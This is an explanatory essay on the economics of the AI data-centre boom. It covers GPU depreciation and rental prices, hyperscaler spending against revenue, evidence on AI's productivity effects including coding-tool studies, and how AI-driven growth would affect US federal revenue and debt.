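Michael Burry, an investor who bets on falling share prices, accused the big technology companies in 2025 of inflating their earnings in this way. There are good reasons to worry that chips will have short useful lives. Soto and colleagues show that the price of a leading GPU has fallen steeply relative to its computing power, which makes older chips less competitive. Heat may also wear chips out faster.

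The usual reply is that a chip too slow for the newest models can still do other work. Carpinelli and colleagues accept this argument and add that companies may be replacing chips less often because chips are improving more slowly. The H100, released in September 2022, is still used to answer users' queries, train small and medium-sized models and adapt existing ones. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the company's computing hardware is durable, productive and in high demand from renters.

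Rents for the H100 support each side in different periods. On SemiAnalysis' index, they fell 58%, from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* shows that prices for one-year contracts had already started rising, from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March.

The recovery continued into the autumn. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, puts the H100's rent on Ornn at $3.28 in early September, up 22% in a month. The four-year-old H100 rented for about 70% as much as the H200 and half as much as the B200.

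A three-year life therefore looks too short for the H100. But rental prices in 2026 don't prove that chips will generally last six years, because companies that couldn't get Blackwell chips were bidding for whatever was available. The price gap between new and old chips also changes quickly. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculates that the B200 cost $0.28 an hour more to rent than the H200 in November 2025, when supply was plentiful, but $1.80 more a few months into 2026, after new AI models had increased demand for the newer chip.

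An old chip can stay profitable at a very low rent, since running costs of $190,000 a year for 72 GPUs come to about 30 cents per GPU-hour. But it also takes up space and electricity that a newer chip could use. Where power is scarce, replacing a working chip may make sense because the new one would earn several times as much from the same grid connection.

A chip that lasts six years may still earn most of its money early. If its rent falls by 30% a year, about three-quarters of its six-year rent arrives in the first three years, but a company that spreads the chip's cost evenly over the six years will have recorded only half of it by then. Burry's claim that early profits look too good and Huang's claim that the chips remain useful would then both be right.

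### What frequent replacement does to GDP and cash flow

A data centre's contribution to GDP after depreciation depends heavily on how often the owner replaces the servers. For example, a data centre might have 1,000 racks, each earning $1.8 million a year after running costs, as in the case with discounts and idle time. The owner replaces the same number of racks every year, at $3 million each.

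| Life of a rack | Added to GDP each year | Cost of replacements each year | Left after replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.8 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 3 years | $1.8 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 2 years | $1.8 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.3 billion |

The data centre's computing services add roughly the same amount to GDP in every row. The last column is the owner's free cash flow, meaning the cash left from operations after capital expenditure. It is also roughly what the data centre adds to net domestic product, because in a data centre of constant size the yearly loss of value equals the cost of replacements. (The table ignores wear on the building and the small domestic contribution to making the new racks.)

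Carpinelli and colleagues think that fears about short chip lives are partly overstated because payback is so quick, but they are more concerned about the effect on free cash flow. If demand for computing has risen permanently, companies must keep replacing servers at a high rate to meet it.

New racks do more work than the ones they replace, so the owner gets more computing for the same $3 million. Competitors get the same improvement, which tends to push down the price of each calculation, so customers may end up with most of the benefit.

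### Revenue against spending

Carpinelli and colleagues conclude from the one-year payback that, if data centres are full and most of their services go to final users, yearly sales from new data centres should be about as large as the investment in them, and GDP should rise accordingly within months.

Company accounts suggest a slower return. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had revenue of about $350 billion in the year to September 2025 and were growing by well over 20% a year. Growth of 25% would mean about $70 billion more revenue than the year before. Large technology companies spent $245 billion on capital assets in 2024, about three and a half times that increase.

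That comparison is rough and probably understates the return. The $245 billion includes spending by companies such as Meta and Tesla, which use most of their computing capacity themselves, and it includes data centres that hadn't opened yet. AI can also increase advertising sales, which don't appear in cloud revenue. But cloud revenue includes a lot of ordinary web hosting and Microsoft's office software, and some of that revenue pays for running the data centres.

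Spending has since accelerated. If the four biggest spenders kept investing $720 billion a year, they would eventually need at least that much annual revenue after running costs to break even. Even if the three cloud businesses had grown by 30%, their revenue in the year to September 2026 would have been only about $455 billion. The hyperscalers are betting on much higher sales, and their current revenue can't show whether those sales will come.

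Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion for the quarter, from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the second quarter, and blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares), which has little to do with whether selling AI is profitable.

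Anthropic's sales covered nearly all of its operating costs, leaving an operating loss of about 3% of revenue. Its future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, are a bigger risk. They total about $895 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet them comfortably only if it keeps growing quickly or spreads the payments over a long time.

AI companies also face falling prices for tokens, the units of text, each about the length of a short word, by which they usually charge. Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices fell by 49% between late August and late November, while rents for B200 GPUs rose by 48%. A company facing both changes would need to produce almost three times as many tokens per GPU-hour to keep its rent at the same share of revenue. Better software and more efficient models can provide some of that increase. 中财网 also reports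 that some trackers show slower growth in token use.

Investors have become more cautious. On 24 November, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 6%, and those of CoreWeave and Nebius, which both rent out AI chips, fell by 11%. Anthropic closed below its initial public offering price. Over October and November, the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Lower share prices make it harder to raise funds, but they aren't evidence that existing data centres are losing money. Higher interest rates alone would reduce what investors pay for profits expected many years from now.

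### Sales to users and sales between AI companies

Adding up the revenue of AI companies counts much of the money more than once. If a law firm pays an AI lab $100, the lab might pay a cloud company $60 for computing, and the cloud company might pay Nvidia $40 for chips. Together the three report $200 of revenue, although only $100 came from the end user.

The payments between these companies are very large. Anthropic rents a whole data centre, Colossus 1, from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had struggled to connect the site to its other data centres. Three months' rent is $3.75 billion, or about 22% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX counts the rent as income from AI, but Anthropic can keep paying only as long as its customers or investors provide the money. SpaceX's tenants can also generally leave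 on 90 days' notice, much shorter than any of the payback periods above.

Some of the money comes from the suppliers. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and OpenAI buys computing from Microsoft. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and is its main cloud provider. Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers, according to 中财网. If one of those customers can't pay its debts, Nvidia could have to pay out on the guarantee and also lose future sales.

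Arrangements like these can be sound. A supplier may have good reason to help a promising customer grow, and Anthropic's revenue now covers most of its spending. But they make demand harder to judge from outside, because a lab can use an investor's money to pay its computing bill for years before it has enough users to cover it.

They also tie lenders to the same few companies. SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* explains that most banks still know little about the economics of AI chips and rely on a customer or guarantor with a good credit rating. Once the hyperscalers can't guarantee any more projects, this lending would stop unless banks learn to judge the chips' likely earnings.

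### The risks of building too much and too little

A company has to order chips and buildings well before it knows how much computing its customers will want. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in late 2025 that demand had grown about tenfold in each of two years, which made the next year's growth almost impossible to predict. If a company orders enough for another tenfold increase and demand only triples, it must pay for idle chips. If it orders too little, it has to turn customers away or find extra computing at short notice.

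Having too little computing capacity can be expensive. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on costly short-term contracts. Carpinelli and colleagues add that a lab short of computing may have to give users weaker models, limit access at busy times or raise prices, any of which could drive customers to competitors. Each company therefore has a reason to order plenty of capacity, even if the industry then builds too much.

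Carpinelli and colleagues think that in that case independent labs would be more vulnerable than diversified companies such as Microsoft or Google, which have other income. Profits could fall fastest at companies that sell little except AI chips. Data-centre owners would still usually prefer renting out chips at a low price to leaving them idle, so an excess of chips could make computing very cheap for the firms that use it.

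Infrastructure can remain useful even when its investors lose money, as happened with railways and telecoms. British investors put huge sums into railways in the 1840s, and many lost heavily after share prices collapsed, but trains still run on many of the lines. In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and companies that had often bought the cable cheaply later used it to carry broadband and video.

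AI data centres would leave behind less of lasting use than the fibre networks did. In Carpinelli and colleagues' example, two-thirds of the $4.5 million goes on the rack, which may be obsolete within a few years. The buildings, power lines and grid connections would last, but they are the smaller part of the cost. A GPU loses much of its value while it sits unused, whereas fibre could sit unused for a decade and still be useful, and new equipment at each end made the same cable faster.

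The chips' short lives would at least help a glut clear sooner. If companies stopped buying new servers, old ones would drop out of use within several years and rental prices could recover. Surplus fibre kept telecoms prices low for much longer because the cable didn't wear out.

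## Whether the investment raises productivity

Railway and fibre-optic investors who lost their money built networks that still made other businesses more efficient. AI could also make its users more efficient, whatever the owners of the data centres earn. Labour productivity (output per hour worked), the usual measure of efficiency, has grown quickly in the United States since 2023, but most of the acceleration probably has causes other than AI. The clearest gains from AI are in particular jobs, above all programming, and only part of those gains has reached finished products.

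### More equipment and better methods

Investment can raise output per hour by giving workers more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. It can also bring better methods, so that the same workers and equipment produce more. Better methods show up in the statistics as total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain:

Growth in output per hour = capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour + TFP growth

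Suppose capital receives 40% of income and capital per hour worked rises by 2%. This adds 0.8 percentage points to growth in output per hour. If output per hour rises by 2%, the other 1.2 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP). A full calculation also separates out changes in workers' education and experience. TFP growth is the remainder, so it includes measurement errors as well as better methods.

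A new data centre raises capital per hour worked as soon as it opens, because a few technicians run billions of dollars' worth of servers. But this adds to productivity growth only while the stock of servers keeps rising faster than hours worked, and servers soon need replacing. Any gain that lasts beyond the building phase has to come from the people and businesses that use AI.

If a law firm pays $100 a year for AI and saves $300 of staff time, the $100 goes to the AI company and its suppliers, and much of it pays for replacing chips. The firm, its staff and its clients keep the other $200 every year, even if the industry stops expanding and only replaces old servers.

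### What the US figures show

Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but by only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The final overall figure may be higher, because BEA later raised its estimate of the quarter's GDP growth. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the whole year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the three earlier quarters must have averaged about 1.6%.

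Productivity growth in a single quarter is a poor guide because the estimate can change substantially. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reports that the Bureau later cut the estimate to 1.8%. Annual figures are steadier, and on that measure growth slowed from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.1% in 2025 while spending on AI rose sharply.

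Longer averages do show an improvement. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) gives these figures from the San Francisco Fed for the business sector:

| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% |

The San Francisco Fed attributes 1.3 points of the latest 2.5% productivity growth to investment and heavier use of workers and equipment, nearly double their contribution between 2005 and 2022. If the earlier contribution was 0.7 points, these factors account for about 0.6 points of the one-point acceleration. This leaves 0.4 points for everything else, including better methods due to AI. The split doesn't fully isolate AI's effect, because AI servers are part of the extra capital.

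The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. Productivity picked up in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when hardly any companies had built it into their work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board staff, concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small and that most of the pickup began before AI could have caused it. The staff did most of their analysis in June, so it can't reflect the newest models. But Furman came to a similar view in November, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He believes AI has started to raise productivity a little, though the signs are debatable and visible only "if you squint".

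Weak hiring has probably raised measured productivity too. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics says the labour force is growing slowly and total hours are slowing. If businesses meet higher demand without hiring, output per hour rises. AI may be one reason they aren't hiring, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the shortage of new workers.

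### Comparing industries

Economists can look for AI's effect by comparing industries that use it for much of their work with industries that can't. Soto and colleagues sort industries into three groups:

- High exposure: information, finance, and professional and business services.
- Medium exposure: manufacturing, wholesale and retail trade, education and health.
- Low exposure: construction, utilities, transport and warehousing, leisure and hospitality.

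Soto and colleagues sort industries into three groups by exposure to AI and calculate each group's productivity growth by subtracting growth in hours worked from growth in real value added. Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed industries, but it also did so before generative AI existed. If AI were raising productivity growth in those industries, their lead should have widened after 2022. Soto and colleagues found that the trends in all three groups had stayed fairly steady.

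More recent data, however, show faster productivity growth in one industry exposed to AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the sector rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. For the whole economy, the figures were 2.2% and 1.2%.

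The sector has 1.8% of the country's workers, but the data behind the comparison imply that each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so the sector accounts for roughly 7% of output. If the sector grows six percentage points faster than usual, that would add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth. This is almost half the amount by which national productivity growth exceeded its average.

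This could be the widening gap that Soto and colleagues were looking for. But the information sector includes data centres, and filling them with servers raises the sector's output per worker even if the data centres' customers become no more productive. The figure may therefore partly measure the build-out.

### From written code to finished software

Programming is the best place to look for productivity gains among AI users, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) stud­ied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools and when.

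The study compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. A comparison with developers who had not adopted a tool by the same date would have been misleading, because many were probably using AI privately. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code; agents that edit code alongside the developer; and agents that carry out a whole task alone. The table shows activity after a developer had adopted all three.

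| Stage of work | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times, or +180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times, or +50% |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times, or +30% |

A 30% gain in releases is still large. US productivity, growing at 2.1% a year, takes over 12 years to rise that much. The gain has also grown as the tools have improved, from 10% with autocomplete alone.

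It is less clear whether the extra software is worth anything. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. But the study couldn't measure quality directly, and it left out software that companies write for internal use, which may provide much of the economic benefit.

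The study is observational. Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and some may do so just as they start a big project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reviews three randomised trials of the earlier AI tools, in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with AI assistance.

A smaller trial by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found the opposite in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and AI made them 19% slower, although they had expected it to speed them up. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time they save.

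### Bottlenecks

AI speeds up programming more than it speeds up the delivery of finished software, because people still have to review, test and release what AI writes. Bhati cites Google, where a programmer spends about an hour getting an average code change through review. If a project takes 40 hours of writing code and 60 hours of other work, AI that writes the code instantly cuts the total from 100 hours to 60, so the team can finish only two-thirds more projects in the same time.

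Demirer and colleagues measure how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. At zero, extra code is useless without extra review, and at high values it can replace review almost completely. They estimate 0.25, which is low. With equal weights on code and review (my simplification would be too generous for some projects), the standard formula is:

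Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−⅓)

If code and review both start at 1, output is 1. With the same amount of review:

- Twice as much code raises output by 21%.
- Ten times as much code raises it by just under 26%.
- Unlimited code raises it by 26%.

Software passes through several such stages, and each can reduce the gain further. The limit on the gain rises if AI also takes over the later stages. Agents already do some reviewing and testing, so the 30% figure may soon be out of date.

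Other industries have their own bottlenecks. An architect who draws plans twice as fast still waits for planning permission, and the builders take as long as before. This is one reason a 10% improvement in a task rarely becomes a 10% improvement for the firm.

### Delays between investment and measured gains

National productivity can't rise much until many firms use AI for a substantial part of their work. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) uses Census Bureau data to estimate that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025. A survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries found an adoption rate of 69%, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The rates probably differ because of which firms answered, since most American firms are tiny and larger firms are more likely to use AI.

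In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and describe AI adoption as widespread but shallow. The executives believed AI had made their firms more productive, mostly by helping with new products and attracting demand rather than by cutting costs. The measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived.

Companies also have to reorganise before they benefit, and this can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose a firm with 100 workers has five of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Its measured output falls by 5%, because the statistics don't count most such redesign as investment. If output the next year is 10% above its original level, measured growth is almost 16%, which overstates the real improvement. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

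In 1987 the economist Robert Solow pointed out that heavy investment in computers had not shown up in the productivity statistics, and the boom in productivity came only in 1996–2004. AI is spreading faster than computers did, so the delay may be shorter.

Company statements could give an earlier signal. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. But executives who have spent heavily on AI have a reason to say it is working.

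### Gains that GDP misses

Some benefits may never appear in GDP, which values most things at the price people pay. If someone used to pay a translator $200 and now gets an equally good translation from a free chatbot, GDP falls by $200 even though the customer has lost nothing. If the translator finds other work, total output recovers. Governments also can't directly tax a gain that involves no sale.

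Falling prices can also make productivity hard to measure. Statisticians usually measure real output by dividing a firm's revenue by a price index. Suppose an accountant charges $1,000 for a tax return, then uses AI to do the same work in less time and cuts the price to $600. If the index reflects the price cut, measured output stays the same and output per hour rises, but if it doesn't, measured output falls by 40%.

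Changes in the price of AI services are hard to measure. A token from a better model may cost more but do the work of several from an older one, so the price per token can rise while the cost of a given task falls. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because the products now include AI features. If statisticians treat the whole increase as inflation, they leave out the improvement in the products.

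These errors may hide some of AI's benefits, but they can't explain all of the weak evidence. Many economists made similar arguments about free internet services during the years of slow growth after 2005.

### Forecasts

Daron Acemoglu of MIT made the lowest well-known forecast, writing in 2024 that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). He estimated that AI could profitably take over about 4.6% of the economy's tasks, by value, within ten years, and multiplied that share by an average cost saving of about 15%. This gave a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.7% over the whole decade.

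Those inputs came from experiments with early chatbots, so the estimate is now mainly of historical interest. If AI instead made 30% of tasks 25% cheaper, the same method would give a productivity gain of 7.5% over ten years. Moderate forecasts differ mostly in the share of tasks they assume AI will affect, the cost savings on those tasks, and how quickly firms adopt AI.

The US Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity over the coming decade. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026) uses a 2025 forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model to calculate that AI would make GDP about 1.9% larger by 2035. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines larger effects without saying how likely they are.

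| Source | Addition to yearly growth | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points of TFP | Early tools, few profitable uses |
| CBO, 2026 | 0.1 points of TFP | Gradual increase in AI investment and use |
| Penn Wharton, 2025, as applied by Gaudette and Moller | About 0.2 points of GDP | Small but persistent gains |
| Dynan and colleagues, moderate scenarios | 0.5 points of TFP | Gains continue for 30 years, on top of CBO's 0.1 |
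| Dynan and colleagues, largest scenario | 1 point of TFP | As above, with large and permanent job losses |

An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would make GDP about 5% larger after ten years and 16% larger after 30, according to Dynan and colleagues' calculation. Reaching 5% would take something like a 30% productivity gain in a sixth of the economy. That seems possible if other office work makes gains similar to those in programming, but not if the gains are limited to software.

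Dynan and colleagues also give reasons the effect could be small. Public opposition might slow adoption. AI might replace older sources of growth rather than add to them, since American output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years through one major invention after another.

Other forecasters expect far more, because AI is already very capable. Current models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI labs. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, including a million-dollar prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Carollo and colleagues think AI is already speeding up research and development.

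The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a deliberate slowdown. But in a debate that month, AI researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing all human experts before 2029 at about 20% and gave 2040 as a median date for full automation.

Automated research would matter more than cheaper office work. A law firm that halves the time it spends on contracts gains only once, but automated research could raise the growth rate year after year by continuing to produce better methods. New drugs would still need clinical trials, though, and new machines would need factories. If the early dates for automated research are right, CBO's estimate of 0.1 points would be far too low unless such bottlenecks hold back nearly all of the gains.

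### Where the gains arise

AI raises productivity where its users work, which may be far from the data centre. If the law firm in the earlier example is in Germany and the servers are in Ireland, the $200 left after paying for AI stays in Germany, and Ireland gets part of the $100 fee. Irish productivity rises in the same way only if Irish firms use AI too, and they could use servers in another country.

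AI use is already spreading well beyond the places with the most servers. For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise AI-written code in the work of about 160,000 programmers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions (short blocks of code) in the United States, and that the country's lead over others is shrinking.

A nearby data centre can help when the law requires data to stay in the country or when a delay of a fraction of a second matters. Neither applies to most office work. An Australian accountant who pays $10 to use a model in Virginia and saves $60 of working time adds to Australian productivity, even though the $10 is an import.

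## How much revenue faster growth would bring

If AI makes the economy grow faster, governments will collect more tax without raising tax rates. How much more depends largely on how the extra income is split between wages and profits, because the United States usually taxes profits less than wages. American models suggest that even a strong AI boom would close only part of the federal deficit. The most visible gains so far have come from taxes on shares and on pay received in shares, and a fall in the stock market could quickly reverse them.

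### A dollar of wages and a dollar of profit

According to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026), about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from labour. Payroll taxes, which fund Social Security pensions and Medicare, supply 36% of the total. Individual income tax supplies another 49%, about a fifth of which comes from business and investment income.

Suppose AI brings a company an extra $100 and the company spends it all on an employee in the 22% income-tax bracket. The wage is $92.90 and the employer's payroll tax is $7.10. The employee pays another $7.10 in payroll tax and $20.40 in income tax, so the Treasury gets about $35 within the year.

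If the company keeps the $100 as profit, it pays corporate tax at 21%. It might then pay the remaining $79 as a dividend to a shareholder who pays the top rate of 23.8% on investment income. The shareholder owes $18.80, which brings the total tax to about $40. If the $100 had gone to an employee in the top income-tax bracket, at 37%, the tax would also have been about $40, so in theory the two routes raise about the same amount from rich taxpayers.

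In practice the profit usually yields less, because companies don't have to pay dividends and many shareholders owe no tax on them.

| Where the $100 goes | Federal tax now | Federal tax later |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, 22% bracket | $35 | None |
| Wages, top bracket | $40 | None |
| Profit, paid out to a top-rate shareholder | $40 | None |
| Profit, kept by the company; the shareholder sells years later | $21 | Up to $19 |
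| Profit, kept by the company; the shareholder never sells | $21 | None |
| Profit, owned by a retirement account or charitable endowment | $21 | Little or none |

When a company keeps its profit, its shares should become more valuable, but the shareholder owes no tax on the gain until selling them. If the sale comes after 20 years and the gain is still $79, the Treasury gets the $18.80 then. At an interest rate of 4%, that is worth less than $9 today. An investor who needs cash sooner can borrow against the shares. If the investor dies without selling, the heirs count their own gains from the share price on the date of death, and nobody pays income tax on the earlier gain.

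Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* points out that tax-protected shareholders such as retirement accounts and endowments own much of the country's capital. (Savers do pay tax when they take money out of most retirement accounts, but this roughly repays the tax break they received when they put it in.)

Dynan and colleagues estimate what the Treasury would collect on average from the extra capital income that AI generates:

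- Some of this income comes from new investments that only just cover their cost of funding. Write-offs hold the tax rate on these to around 6% for equipment and 21% for buildings, and Dynan and colleagues use 10% overall.
- The rest comes from existing assets and from unusually high profits. Companies pay 21% on it. Shareholders pay an effective 9% on what is left, after allowing for late sales and for gains that escape tax at death. Together that makes 28%.
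- If each kind supplies half of the income, the average is 19%. Dynan and colleagues lower this to 15% to allow for evasion.

The richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal tax. At that rate, an extra $100 of income brings in about $26 in tax. If the full $100 is capital income, taxed at roughly 15%, it brings in only about $15. Profits that companies book abroad could make the 15% rate lower.

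### Revenue in 2030

John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale estimated in July 2026 how a shift from wages to profits would affect federal revenue. If AI raises growth only slowly, revenue in 2030 hardly changes. In their rapid scenario, the economy grows by 3.3% a year while labour's share of income falls. Revenue in 2030 is then up to $216 billion, or 3.3%, above the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecast, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*.

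If labour kept its 2026 share of income, rapid growth would raise roughly twice as much extra revenue as the $216 billion it would bring with a shift towards profits. CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion in 2030, so the smaller gain would cover about a tenth of that year's deficit and the larger about a fifth.

Iselin and Nunn expect more revenue if AI mainly raises the pay of high earners, and less if it narrows the pay gap between workers, because income-tax rates rise with income.

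### Debt over 30 years

Dynan and colleagues look much further ahead. CBO expects federal debt held by the public to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. In their mildest scenario, AI adds half a percentage point to yearly productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion. Debt in 2056 is then lower by 39% of GDP, for these reasons:

- Spending other than interest grows more slowly than GDP: 30 points.
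- Revenue grows slightly faster than GDP: 2 points.
- Existing debt shrinks relative to GDP, minus the cost of higher interest rates: 7 points.

The two-point figure is small for an economy that ends up 16% larger because it includes only the revenue growth that exceeds GDP growth. Suppose that without AI the country would have a GDP of $100, revenue of $18 and spending of $20. With AI, GDP is $116 and revenue is about $21. If spending also grows by 16%, it reaches $23.20, and the deficit is slightly larger in dollars than it would be without AI. The extra revenue reduces debt only if the government doesn't spend it.

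Revenue grows faster than GDP because the income thresholds for higher tax rates rise only with prices, so growth pushes people into higher brackets. The effect is small, raising revenue by 0.14% of GDP after three decades.

Most of the 30 points from spending come from benefit rules and forecasting conventions. New Social Security pensions follow wages, but pensions already being paid follow prices, so they fall behind wages as the economy grows. CBO assumes that faster growth doesn't affect Medicare spending for the first ten years. Spending that Congress approves every year, such as defence and education, would shrink from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

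Politicians may well not let spending fall relative to GDP. Defence spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades, and the rest of the annually approved budget has shown none for six. For this reason, Dynan and colleagues call the improvement "at least partly illusory". If Congress kept all spending other than interest in line with GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points would remain.

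Existing debt contributes only 7 points because CBO assumes that interest rates rise by about as much as productivity growth. When debt is about as large as GDP, an extra half-point of growth shrinks the debt ratio by about half a percentage point a year, but an extra half-point of interest eventually adds the same amount back. The effect of growth comes sooner, because the government pays the new rate only as old bonds mature. If AI didn't raise interest rates at all, debt in 2056 would be lower by another 12% of GDP. That could happen if the boom attracted enough foreign money.

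Dynan and colleagues also change who receives the extra income and how many people lose their jobs:

| Extra productivity growth per year | Who gets the extra income | Fewer people in work | Cut in debt after 30 years | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion | None | 39% of GDP | 136% of GDP |
| 0.5 points | Richest fifth | None | 49% | 126% |
| 0.5 points | Richest fifth | 2% | 49% | 126% |
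| 1 point | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 6% | 49% | 126% |
| 1 point | Workers and capital owners in the richest fifth | 6% | 94% | 81% |

Debt falls further when the richest fifth get all the gains, because they pay 25.9% of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for the average household. The last two rows show how much the type of income matters. With twice the extra growth, the government is no better off if all of the gain goes to capital, but debt ends up lower than it is today if some of it goes to high earners' wages.

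The rows with job losses are too optimistic, since Dynan and colleagues leave out the cost of helping people who lose their jobs. An earlier Yale model gives an idea of that cost. It assumes that AI raises productivity growth to 2.5% a year for five years, up from 1.8% over the past decade. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* reports these results:

| Case | Federal debt in 2035 |
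|---|---|
| No AI surge | 118% of GDP |
| AI surge, full employment | 100% |
| AI surge, job losses, $5,500 a year for each displaced worker | 108% |
| AI surge, job losses, $42,000 a year for each displaced worker | 112% |

The $5,500 is about what the government now spends on unemployment benefits, and the $42,000 is the average value of retirement benefits. With the larger amount, two-thirds of the improvement disappears.

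### Deficits in 2036

The largest improvement is in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, where Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) model a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity and find that it could cut the yearly deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036. Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, puts the saving at $2.2 trillion. Some of that would come from lower government costs, particularly in health programmes, where administration makes up a quarter of spending.

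That result assumes an ordinary productivity boom. Harris and colleagues then add five effects that are more specific to AI:

- Better medicine could add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036, all of them entitled to benefits.
- About 6 million fewer people could be working.
- Income could move from wages to profits, which lowers the average tax rate.
- Higher interest rates could add about $60 billion to the cost of federal debt.
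- An arms race in military AI could add more than $350 billion to defence spending over ten years.

Together these could offset more than half of the gain, which would leave the deficit above 4% of GDP. Interest and defence account for little of this, since they come to less than $100 billion in an average year. Three million more pensioners, at $42,000 each, would cost about $126 billion. These three items add up to only a tenth of $2.2 trillion, so most of the loss must come from the smaller workforce and the shift towards profits, which are also the hardest effects to predict.

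Harris, Mehrotra and So's *The Fiscal Frontier* (2024) used an earlier version of the model. Its estimates of AI's effect on the deficit by 2044 ranged from an increase of 1% of GDP to a reduction of 1.5%, depending on how much AI lengthened lives, changed the cost of health care and raised productivity.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Iselin and Nunn count only revenue, and only up to 2030, which gives faster growth just a few years to accumulate. Their $216 billion is roughly 0.6% of GDP. Harris and colleagues also count spending, look six years further ahead and assume a much bigger productivity gain. They find that GDP growth affects the deficit far more than anything else in their model, so the difference in assumed growth probably explains most of the gap between 0.6% and 4% of GDP.

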